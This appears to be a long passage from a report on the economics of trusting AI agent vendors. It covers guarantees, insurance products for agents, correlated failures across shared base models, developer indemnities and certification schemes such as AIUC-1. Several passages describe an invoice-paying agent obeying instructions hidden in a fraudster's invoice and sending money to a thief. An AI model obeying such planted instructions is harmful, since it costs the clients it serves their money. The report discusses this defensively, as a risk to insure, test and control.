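This protection requires even honest new vendors to pay a non-refundable fee equal to the trust they first receive, so a vendor would have to spend $1,000 to become eligible for its first $1,000 payment. Sparse networks also block some honest trade. In a network of 1,055 participants built from Ethereum transactions in 2026, only half of 100 sample payments went through under the loosest limits that Zhang and colleagues report. Nearly all did in larger, denser artificial networks. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

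Faults that surface late weaken this limit too, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If a client notices nothing wrong before the deadline, the program restores the trust and the vendor can cheat again. If the client gives good feedback in the meantime, the limit rises. A client that starts by trusting a vendor with $1,000 could pay $1,000, then $2,000, then $4,000, and lose $7,000 before the first fault appears. A longer deadline would give clients more time to notice faults, but honest vendors would wait longer to regain the trust they need for their next sale.

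## Third-party guarantees and insurance

Under a guarantee, a marketplace, an insurer or a larger firm promises to pay in the start-up's place, so the client does not have to trust that a start-up with no assets will find $40,000.

A guarantor's promise can be credible for the same reason as the established vendor's promise to run its tests. Suppose a marketplace earns a profit of $100 a month on each of 2,000 contracts between clients and agent vendors. At the discount rate of 2% a month, that income is worth $10 million, or $5,000 per contract. Now suppose the marketplace refuses a valid $40,000 claim, and there is a 50% chance that its other clients hear about it. On average, the refusal costs more than it saves if more than 16 of the 2,000 clients would leave on hearing the news. A new vendor benefits from this credibility as soon as it joins the marketplace.

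### What a guarantee does to the vendor's incentives

The guarantee compensates the client, but by itself it gives the vendor no new reason to run its tests. The newcomer still saves $30,000 by skipping them and risks only $25,000 of reputational capital.

The newcomer's incentives may even get worse. A client that expects a refund may check its accounts less often, which makes discovery less likely. A client that gets its money back also has less reason to leave. If refunds halved the chance that the client leaves after a discovery, the newcomer's expected loss from skipping the tests would fall from $12,500 to $6,250. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else pays for the damage.

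A guarantor bears the cost of bad work, so it has a reason to make checks that a client with one bookkeeper cannot. It can screen vendors before accepting them, which helps clients avoid incompetent ones. As with a surety, screening alone cannot deter accepted vendors from doing bad work.

Monitoring can give the vendor a reason to test each new version of its agent, if the guarantor refuses to cover that version until it has seen the test results. If the client insists on cover, the vendor cannot sell an untested version, so it gains nothing by skipping the tests.

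A guarantor can also charge by risk. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that skipping the tests adds a 5% chance each year that a client loses $40,000. If the guarantor can see that a vendor skipped the tests, it would charge that vendor an extra $2,000 a year per client. The established vendor, with twenty clients, would pay an extra $40,000 a year. If it releases one new version a year, running the tests would cost it less, at $30,000.

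The newcomer would pay only $2,000 more if it skipped the $30,000 tests, so it would still skip them. With a single client, that is sensible, since the tests cost fifteen times the loss they prevent. But if most of the $30,000 goes on inventing realistic forgeries, a guarantor could build one set and use it to test 100 newcomers' agents, which would cut the cost of the forgeries to about $300 per vendor. This would give small vendors some of the advantage that large ones get from spreading fixed costs over many clients.

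Risk-based premiums also give a vendor with no assets a reason to reduce its risk, because the vendor pays the premium before anything goes wrong. A deductible, the part of each loss that the insured firm pays itself, does not give such a vendor the same incentive, because a vendor that cannot pay a $35,000 court award cannot pay a $35,000 deductible either.

### Three tests of marketplace guarantees

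*Steering in Online Markets* (Barach, Golden and Horton, 2019) provides the best evidence on whether guarantees help buyers choose. From November 2013 to August 2014, a large online labour market put a "guaranteed" badge on some freelancers' applications and chose at random which employers saw the badges. If an employer hired one of these freelancers and was unhappy with the first two weeks of work, the site refunded what the employer had spent in that time. The experiment covered 36,264 job openings and more than a million applications.

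Freelancers received a guarantee if they scored above a cut-off in a statistical model that used their experience, skills and proposed wage. Those above the cut-off had completed 26 previous jobs on average, compared with 12 for those below it.

The badge strongly affected whom employers hired. Among applicants with the highest scores, it raised the chance of being hired by about 20%. But it hardly affected whether employers hired anyone. Employers who saw no badges filled 36.2% of their openings, and those who saw badges filled 0.6 percentage points more, a difference that could easily be chance. If fear of wasting money had kept many employers from hiring, the promise of a refund should have persuaded more of them to hire.

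In a follow-up experiment, some employers saw a "recommended" label, with no refund attached, instead of the guarantee. The label steered them just as effectively. A recommended freelancer could ask for about 16% more and still be as attractive to employers as without the label. Employers evidently valued the site's recommendation more than the refund. The site later dropped the guarantee and kept the recommendations.

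The site made small refunds, totaling about $110,000 to roughly 600 employers, or about $180 each. The largest was $2,700. It returned only what employers had paid. The invoice client fears losing far more than the vendor's fee, so a promise of compensation may matter more to that client. The freelancers did not know about the guarantee, so the experiment could not show whether a guarantee changes sellers' conduct.

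*Can Warranties Substitute for Reputations?* (Roberts, 2011) studied an online auction market for tractors in which the marketplace itself promised buyers their money back. If buyers had trusted this promise, they should have cared less about each seller's record. Roberts found that the promise did not replace reputation, either in the price a tractor fetched or in its chance of selling. The most likely reasons were that buyers were slow to respond to the policy and doubted that they would get their money back after a fraud.

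On eBay, buyer protection partly replaced reputation. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) found that the protection reduced the premium sellers earned from eBay's badge for good service. It also improved sellers' conduct and caused low-quality sellers to leave the market at a higher rate. The estimated gain in total welfare was 2.9%.

### What could reconcile the three results

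The labour-market experiment does not really conflict with the other two studies, because its guarantee covered only selected freelancers and employers could tell from the badge whom the site thought best. A guarantee that covers a whole market doesn't help buyers tell which seller is better. It can reduce the value of a good reputation only by reducing buyers' losses from a bad purchase or by improving the worst sellers.

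Roberts and *Reputation and Regulations* are harder to reconcile, since both studied promises by the marketplace as a whole. Perhaps eBay's buyers believed they would be paid and the tractor buyers did not. James Andreoni's experiments in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Contract Enforcement* (2005) support this explanation. Sellers who offered "satisfaction guaranteed" behaved better even when they were free to ignore the promise, but the offer built trust and made trade more efficient only when a third party enforced it.

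Who ultimately pays for the refund also matters. eBay's rules let it recover a refund from a seller it finds at fault, so a seller who cheats can lose the sale price, which would help explain why sellers' conduct improved. Cai, Jin and colleagues argued in their study of Eachnet that protection can encourage cheating when the marketplace absorbs the cost. These explanations are plausible, but the studies also differ in goods, dates and purchase size, and none tests one explanation against another.

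*Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience* (Che, Katayama and colleagues, 2020) suggests that sellers with the shortest records gain most from a warranty. It compared eBay auctions in which the same seller offered similar used cars with and without a warranty. Cars with a warranty sold for more, but the premium shrank as the seller's feedback score rose. An earlier draft put the premium at about 24% for the quarter of sellers with the lowest scores and almost nothing for the quarter with the highest. These warranties applied to a particular car, and some were the manufacturer's own, which may have made them easier to believe than a website's general promise.

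The invoice newcomer might therefore gain a lot from a guarantee, if it can get one. A guarantor that relies on past jobs, as the labour market's main model did, will mostly choose vendors that need no help. The site also used a separate model to find a few promising newcomers. A guarantor of agents could do this better by testing each newcomer's agent on forged invoices.

### Exclusions and express cover in late 2026

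An insurer could act as the vendor's guarantor. A software firm normally relies on errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays when a client sues over faulty professional work. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, and cyber insurance covers break-ins and lost data. Insurers wrote most of these policies without AI agents in mind. The industry calls cover "silent" when the policy neither includes nor excludes AI.

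Silent cover leaves the client unsure whether a loss is insured. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent obeys it. A cyber policy may pay for unauthorised access to a computer system, but the agent opened the invoice as part of its job, so the access may not count as unauthorised. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a question that depends on disputed wording.

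Insurers faced the same problem when the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 led to claims under policies that never mentioned cyberattacks. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then required clearer wording in property insurance. Some insurers are now removing the ambiguity about AI by excluding it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has produced exclusions for generative AI that an insurer can attach to a general liability policy, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 exclusions were spreading through errors-and-omissions policies as well. These matter more to the invoice vendor than the general liability exclusions, because its clients would be suing over lost money.

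Other insurers now name AI in their policies. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October that some British insurers were moving towards covering AI explicitly, while American insurers were still focused on excluding it. In September, the British insurer CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy, following its rival Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*), but that type of policy would not help a client whose agent paid a thief.

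Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were specialising. Munich Re has insured against a model's performance getting worse over time since 2018, while Armilla, which launched a product with backing from Lloyd's in April 2025, emphasises false output and broader liability. AIUC sells cover linked to a standard for agents, which the next chapter discusses. The comparison probably overstates how much is insured, because it counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, even though a court would look at the contract.

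#### Cowbell

The new policy closest to the invoice example comes from Cowbell, an insurer that will sell it to small and medium-sized American firms from 1 January 2027. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes it as cover for events that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out. It covers an "AI incident", which includes an agent that exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or follows a manipulator's instructions. *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the policy can reimburse money that a firm loses this way and cannot recover. It can also pay to investigate the incident and correct the agent's output.

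This policy suits the client better than the vendor. A client that buys it can claim for its own lost money if its agent pays a forged bill. The vendor would instead need cover for a lawsuit by the client, since the client is the one that lost the money. Insurance Journal lists lawsuits over discrimination, copyright and trademarks, injury, and property damage, but not over a client's lost money, so the vendor would have to check the policy's wording before telling clients that it had cover.

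A policy that the client buys does little to deter the vendor. The insurer can usually sue the vendor after paying a claim, but, like a surety, it would recover little if the vendor were judgment-proof.

#### Harbor

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, combines insurance with monitoring. It announced its plans in October 2026, with $10 million from investors. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports that Harbor's software lists every agent a company runs, checks each decision against the company's rules, and blocks decisions that break them. The software reassesses an agent's risk whenever the model, tools or data change. Harbor then insures the remaining risk, and Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the company wants to put its own money behind that risk.

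This design addresses two problems from earlier chapters. A vendor could not quietly switch to a cheaper base model, and Harbor would lose money if it measured risk carelessly. But Harbor's customers are banks, insurers and other regulated companies. A newcomer with a single client would benefit only if that client, or a marketplace, paid for the monitoring.

Insurance Journal's articles on Cowbell and Harbor give no limits or premiums, so they don't show whether either company's insurance would cover a $200,000 loss or how much the insurance would cost. They also report no paid claims. Cowbell's policy is not yet on sale.

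### Why insurers find agents hard to price

Harbor says that insurers lack the claims history they need to price agents. Waiting for that history will not fully solve the problem, because vendors may change their base models in the meantime. Suppose an insurer covers 100 vendors, each with one client that has 3,600 invoices a year. After a year, the insurer has data on 360,000 payments. It should have seen about 36 errors if the agents misdirect one payment in 10,000, and about four if they misdirect one in 100,000. That difference is large enough to tell whether the group's error rate is high or low. But if the vendors changed base models halfway through the year, half the data describe software they no longer use.

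Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) make this argument for the whole industry in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They note that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so records of past losses quickly go out of date. They recommend that insurers set prices partly by testing agents directly, much as cyber insurers can hire people to attack a customer's systems, and that insurers share incident data, as doctors and insurers did with malpractice claims in a project that helped reduce deaths. The lead author works for AIUC, which stands to gain if this market grows, though contributors also came from the insurer QBE, the broker Aon and several universities.

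Insurers may also know too little about the firms they already cover. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys differed in their respondents and questions, but the gap suggests that many insurers do not screen customers closely.

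If an insurer screens poorly and charges every vendor the same premium, it attracts unreliable vendors and drives out the rest, which is the lemons problem from the first chapter. But an insurer cannot spend several days of an engineer's time screening a vendor that pays $2,000 a year, and sureties have the same difficulty with small bonds. Automated tests would help. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers work with the developers of base models, who could track a vendor's usage and controls through their own systems.

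Leung and colleagues argue that some agents need controls before they need insurance. These agents have what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can be an easy target for hidden instructions. The invoice agent has all three, because it holds the client's records, reads invoices from anyone and sends out payments. An obvious control is to have its bank pay only approved suppliers.

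### One hundred vendors on one base model

An insurer can promise to pay out far more money than it holds because its customers rarely all have losses in the same year. But if the customers' agents share a base model, many of them may have losses at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 newcomers like the invoice vendor. Each has one client and a 5% chance each year of a fault that costs the client $40,000. The insurer expects five claims a year, or $200,000. It wants enough money to pay every claim in at least 199 years out of 200, roughly the standard EU law sets for insurers. The money comes from the vendors' premiums and the insurer's own capital, on which its investors expect to earn 10% a year. The table ignores administrative costs.

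| | Independent faults | All 100 fail together | Mixed: 4% risk of a separate fault, 1% risk of a shared one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $200,000 | $200,000 | $198,000 |
| Money needed to pay claims | $440,000 | $4 million | $4 million |
| Annual premium per vendor | $2,200 | $5,500 | $5,400 |

If vendors' faults are independent, the chance of more than eleven claims in a year is 0.4%, so $440,000 is enough to cover claims in almost every year. If all the vendors fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 95% of years and $4 million in the other 5%. The average annual payout is the same in both cases, but the premium is two and a half times as high when the vendors fail together, which takes most of the newcomer's $6,000 annual profit.

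The mixed case is more realistic and nearly as expensive. Even a 1% chance of a shared failure requires the insurer to hold $4 million. If the insurer excluded that failure, the premium would fall from $5,400 to about $1,800, even though this would remove only a fifth of the expected losses. This explains why Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures of the base model's developer. The exclusion makes insurance affordable for the vendor but leaves its client without cover for a failure that affects every other client in the same year.

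A large insurer could charge less than the table suggests. If it also insures ships and factories, the same capital can back all of these risks, and a $4 million loss is small for it. A specialist start-up has less capital to absorb losses. Harbor's $10 million would cover no more than 250 claims of $40,000 unless a larger insurer backs it.

Diversification stops helping at a larger scale. With 100,000 clients instead of 100, the shared failure would cost $4 billion. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times, as cited by Leung and colleagues, that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's very large AI loss but cannot readily price a developer's error that hits many customers at once.

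#### How closely failures are linked

The example assumes that a shared fault hits every vendor. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents on the same model make the same mistakes when they answer forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors was about 0.68, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. When the errors of n agents have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth

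n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Ten agents on one model were therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones. The same formula gives only about 1.5 for 100 agents, so adding customers on the same model would hardly diversify the insurer's risk.

An insurer may reduce its risk less than it hopes by covering vendors that use different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models. But forecasts exaggerate the problem, because a surprising event makes even independent forecasters wrong in the same direction. Better evidence comes from work cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

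None of these studies measured money lost by agents at work. Two invoice vendors that use the same model may have different checks, so one may catch a fault that the other misses. An insurer could encourage such differences by charging less to vendors that adopt model updates on different dates, so that the rest can learn from the first failures, or to vendors that use a simple program to check each account number.

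### Indemnities from base-model developers

The developer of the base model is the obvious party to cover failures that begin with its own updates, because it controls the risk and usually has far more money than a small vendor. Developers already offer business customers some indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of certain legal claims. In 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced one for copyright claims over their models' output. These typically excluded customers who knowingly infringed or switched off safety features.

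A copyright indemnity does not compensate a client whose agent sent $20,000 to a fraudster. Developers have good reason not to cover every misdirected payment. Whether such a payment goes through often depends on the vendor's own checks, and a vendor would have less reason to pay for those checks if the developer covered the losses.

A narrower indemnity, limited to failures caused by a model update, would avoid much of this moral hazard and give the developer another reason to test its updates. But after a faulty update, the developer would face claims from thousands of vendors in the same week and have to argue with each over whether the update or the vendor's instructions had caused the loss. A cap on liability could also make the indemnity almost worthless. If the newcomer pays the developer $100 a month and the cap is a year's fees, it could recover at most $1,200.

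If a vendor has no assets, its insurer excludes failures of the base model, and the model's developer covers only copyright claims, the client bears the loss from a bad model update. The EU's new product liability rules do not change this, because they do not cover a company's financial losses.

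## Certification and who vouches for the certifier

A certifier states that a vendor or its agent meets a published standard, which can help a client decide whether to give the agent access to its bank account. The risk of losing the certificate can also deter misconduct by a vendor whose clients require one. Certification does not compensate the client after a loss.

Certificates can cover quite different things:

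- The vendor's procedures, such as a rule that somebody tests each new version before release. ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, works this way.
- Test results for one version of the agent, such as how many forged invoices it caught.
- Conduct over time, such as how often past customers complained.

Good procedures do not guarantee a good agent, and test results go out of date when the agent changes. Conduct is closest to what clients care about, but luck affects it too. Suppose a certifier withdrew a vendor's certificate after any misdirected payment. The established invoice vendor's twenty clients receive 72,000 invoices a year, so the vendor would have a 51% chance of losing its certificate each year even if its agent misdirected only one payment in 100,000.

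eBay faced this problem with its badge for good sellers. In 2016 it removed most buyers' reports from the criteria and added direct measures of what sellers did. Hui, Jin and Liu, in *Designing Quality Certificates*, explain the trade-off: buyers' reports are more relevant to buyers, but a seller that can lose its badge through bad luck has less reason to make an effort. The redesign immediately changed which sellers held the badge.

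### When a certificate is informative

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used Bayes' rule to work out when a certificate should make a buyer more confident. Good vendors must be more likely to hold it than bad ones:

P(certificate | good vendor) > P(certificate | bad vendor).

Suppose half of invoice vendors are careful and half careless. A certifier uses the earlier trial on 50 forged invoices, which a careful vendor's agent passes 61% of the time and a careless vendor's agent about 0.5% of the time. A client that sees the certificate can be 99% sure that the vendor is careful. If the certifier passed everyone who paid, the client could be only 50% sure.

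Certification costs careless vendors more than careful ones because they fail the test more often. If each attempt costs $500 and vendors can try until they pass, a careful vendor spends about $830 on average and a careless one about $97,000. A high fee alone would not separate them, because at the normal price a careless vendor earns $9,600 a year from each client and a careful one earns $6,000, so the careless vendor can afford the fee more easily. A careless vendor that expected to win twenty clients might even pay the $97,000, so the certifier should limit retakes. With three attempts, 94% of careful vendors would pass, compared with 1.5% of careless ones.

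The certifier also needs a reason to fail anyone. Suppose it has 200 vendors and makes $2,000 a year from each. At the usual discount rate of 2% a month, each vendor is worth about $8,300 to it, and all 200 are worth about $1.7 million. If clients have a 50% chance of learning about a false certificate, issuing one to keep a vendor loses money on average if more than two vendors would leave once clients found out.

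But if 100 of the 200 vendors are careless, refusing them all would cost the certifier half its business. That is as much as it would expect to lose from a 50% chance of a scandal that closed it down.

### A badge that helped sellers with short records

eBay introduced its "Top Rated Seller" badge in Britain in September 2009. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, measured its value by comparing near-identical listings from the same seller with and without the badge. eBay reviewed sellers on the 20th of each month, so a small change in a seller's record could add or remove the badge overnight while the goods stayed the same.

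The 2014 draft by Elfenbein and colleagues covers 1.6 million such comparisons from nearly 23,000 sellers. The badge made a sale 7% more likely, even after adjustment for how prominently eBay displayed each listing. Buyers would pay about 7% more for an item with the badge, or £0.89 on an item priced at £14. The badge could give buyers new information because eBay tracked how often a seller received very low ratings, while buyers saw only average ratings.

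Sellers with shorter records gained more from the badge. Its effect was 45% larger for sellers at the 25th percentile of feedback scores than for those at the 75th. It was also larger in product categories where few other sellers had a badge.

None of these sellers was a newcomer, however. The median feedback score in the sample was 1,562, and a seller needed at least 100 sales or £2,000 of revenue in the previous year to qualify. An agent marketplace with a similar rule would leave new vendors without the "Overall Pick" label that strongly influenced AI shoppers in the experiments described earlier. If the marketplace instead awarded the label for catching forged invoices, a vendor could earn it before signing its first client.

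If a certificate let the invoice vendor charge 7% more, it would be worth $840 a year to the newcomer and $16,800 to the established vendor. Clients who entrust an agent with their bank accounts might pay a larger premium than people buying £14 goods, but a fixed-price certificate would still be harder for the newcomer to afford.

### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman checked about half a million popular sites against data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software signed up for each site's emails and installed its downloads to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

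Untrustworthy sites were therefore more than twice as likely to hold the seal as trustworthy ones (0.38% against 0.17%). The seal failed the condition above, and a visitor who knew this should have trusted a site less for displaying it. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reports the same pattern.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's tests differed from TRUSTe's rules. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Even if both claims were true, the seal could still mislead visitors if it appealed most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other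 ways.

TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' self-assessments. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It reviewed 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. It had little to lose by being wrong, since it told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates.

The quality of certified sites fell over time. In Edelman's data, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were classed as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman suggests that the first members gave the seal a good name, and worse sites could then profit from it until users noticed. The figures for earlier members are based on their later behaviour, so they are only a rough guide to what those sites were like when TRUSTe certified them.

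A rival, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Only three of the 287 sites in the sample with its privacy seal failed, although 287 is too few to be confident that its sites were better than average. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and eventually closed the privacy seal to new applicants. Careful manual certification may be too slow and expensive for a market with thousands of small vendors.

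### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants chose their own auditors. At most plants, proper measurements would have cost more than the average audit fee, so auditors were evidently skipping some of them.

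Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. For half of them, chosen at random, they changed the system in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
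3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met a pollution limit. The new system made such reports 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most, though other evidence suggests that pay for accuracy helped.

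A marketplace for agents could copy this system by assigning auditors at random, repeating a fifth of their tests and dropping any auditor it catches passing a bad agent. An auditor that makes $50,000 a year from the marketplace would have about $208,000 of future profit at stake, so a one-in-five chance of losing it would outweigh any bribe below about $42,000. A vendor would not pay that much to avoid $30,000 of tests.

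### The allegations against Delve

Business customers often ask a software start-up for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses its security controls. The start-up usually chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat.

In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence and steering customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks (IANS, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). Delve disputes the allegations. According to the newsletter 1 Smart Business Story, it attributes similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates.

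IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may face the legal consequences. An honest start-up could find that the report it had shown its customers was worthless.

Clarence Chio, chief executive of the software company Coverbase, argues that buyers treat a SOC 2 report as permission to stop checking. A false report can be worse than none, because a client that would have tried the invoice agent on 50 forgeries might skip that trial after seeing the report.

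### AIUC-1

Even a sound SOC 2 report does not cover risks specific to agents, such as instructions hidden in an invoice. AIUC-1, a standard the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, covers these risks. It has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes how a vendor gets certified:

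1. The vendor defines which agent the assessment will cover.
2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps it fix any gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic threats, such as hidden instructions, and looks for invented answers, leaked data and unsafe use of tools.
4. The auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard.

The process usually takes four to eight weeks. Afterwards, AIUC retests the agent every quarter and the audit recurs every year.

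AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), gives an example close to the invoice agent. To stop an agent from using the wrong payment tool, a vendor would restrict which tools the agent can use, limit its transactions and record every action. An independent tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions would be a supplementary control.

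These controls could stop a $200,000 payment over the agent's limit, but might not stop payment of a forged $20,000 invoice within the limit, because the agent would be using an approved tool in an approved way. The invoice client should therefore ask whether the tests included forged invoices.

#### Who has the certificate

Several companies have earned AIUC-1 certification. Fieldguide, which makes agents for auditors, announced its certificate in May 2026 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). BlackLine followed in November and said it was the first platform for agents in financial operations to qualify (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Of these companies, BlackLine's business is the closest to the invoice vendor's.

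ElevenLabs, a voice agent provider, says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. If the tests were spread evenly, there would be about 417 per category. An agent that failed 0.5% of the time in one category would have a 12% chance of passing all of that category's tests.

A competitor, Klaimee, offers certification and insurance in under 24 hours, based on public data, 30 questions and more than 100 test prompts. Klaimee lists five kinds of failure, so it might test each with about 20 prompts. An agent that failed 10% of the prompts for one kind would then have the same 12% chance of passing them all. If clients treat the two certificates as equal, vendors will have little reason to choose the more demanding one.

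A small vendor may save work by building on a certified platform. AiNews reports that, according to ElevenLabs, agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75% of AIUC-1's requirements. One agent that handles property enquiries was certified in four weeks with help from ElevenLabs' engineers. A newcomer without such help would spend more of its own time, and even a $5,000 annual bill would take most of its $6,000 profit.

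#### Lovable and its insurance

Lovable, whose AI agent builds software from users' written descriptions, announced its certificate in July 2026. Stan (2026) reported in August, in *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s*, that certification comes with a Lloyd's of London policy, which protects the agent's customers if it fails in a way that AIUC-1 was meant to rule out.

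Certificates may not all come with such insurance. Lovable's announcement (2026) describes the requirements and tests but doesn't mention insurance. *New Framework Support* (2026), by the compliance software company Drata, describes insurance that "can be paired" with the standard. A client should ask to see the policy and check who can claim, for which losses and up to what limit.

The certificate also applies to Lovable's own agent. It covers whether that agent writes secure code by default, but it does not certify every program customers build with it. An invoice vendor that used Lovable to write its software would still need a certificate for its own agent. An assessment of the base model would not be enough either because, as AIUC points out in its submission, such an assessment cannot establish whether the vendor's own setup has adequate controls.

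### Selling both the certificate and the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, helps vendors meet it, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Zeltser also points out that vendors choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

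AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. One of them, Kvist, told Fortune that agents need independent testers, just as cars do. Car insurers helped create crash-test standards because they paid for the accidents.

Whether this argument works depends on how much of each loss the certifier bears. Suppose a company that sells both products makes $10,000 a year from each vendor before claims. It discovers that a vendor has skipped its tests on forged invoices, which adds $2,000 a year in expected claims for each client. The table shows what the company gains or loses by certifying the vendor anyway, without raising the premium.

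| | Newcomer (1 client) | Established vendor (20 clients) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra expected claims | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Result if the certifier bears all claims | $8,000 gain | $30,000 loss |
| Result if it bears a tenth of claims | $9,800 gain | $6,000 gain |

Insurance gives the certifier a strong reason to reject the careless established vendor only if the certifier pays more than a quarter of the claims. It gives the certifier no such reason to reject the newcomer, so the founders' argument is weakest for the smallest vendors. If insurers at Lloyd's pay most of the claims, AIUC's main risk is that those insurers stop working with it. The insurers have a reason to check AIUC's certificates and more expertise than a client with one bookkeeper.

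A certifier can also approve a risky vendor and charge it more. The price and availability of AIUC's insurance depend on the audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). Two vendors with the same certificate could therefore pay very different premiums, and a client would learn more from the premium than from the certificate. A client could ask each vendor how much it pays per $1,000 of cover.

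Insurance gives the certifier little reason to be strict about harm the policy does not cover. AIUC-1's society requirements include safeguards against agents being used in cyberattacks, whose victims may be strangers with no claim on the policy. Zeltser notes that vendors can meet some of the society and safety requirements with documents alone.

Outside supervision of certifiers would help. ISO/IEC (2025) sets rules on impartiality, conflicts of interest and liability for organisations that certify AI management systems. AIUC, by contrast, accredits its own auditors. In October 2026 it partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, to offer a joint certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership would reduce AIUC's conflict of interest if the AICPA could discipline auditors or overrule AIUC.

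A certifier could also be an organization that doesn't sell insurance. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop on certifying agents that are loyal to consumers and on whether Consumer Reports should lead that work. The idea is still at an early stage.

### How long a test result stays valid

Suppose the invoice vendor releases a new version of its agent every week. Each release has some chance of introducing a serious fault, which remains until the certifier's next test finds it. The table shows the chance that the agent has acquired at least one such fault since its last test.

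| Chance of a fault in each release | After 1 week | After 13 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 12% | 41% |
| 5% | 5% | 49% | 93% |

If a vendor releases weekly, a client that accepts a 5% risk of a fault could rely on a certification result for about a year when each release has a 0.1% chance of introducing one, but for only five weeks when the chance is 1%. With monthly releases, those five weeks would become five months. An expiry date based on the number and type of changes would therefore make more sense than a fixed period.

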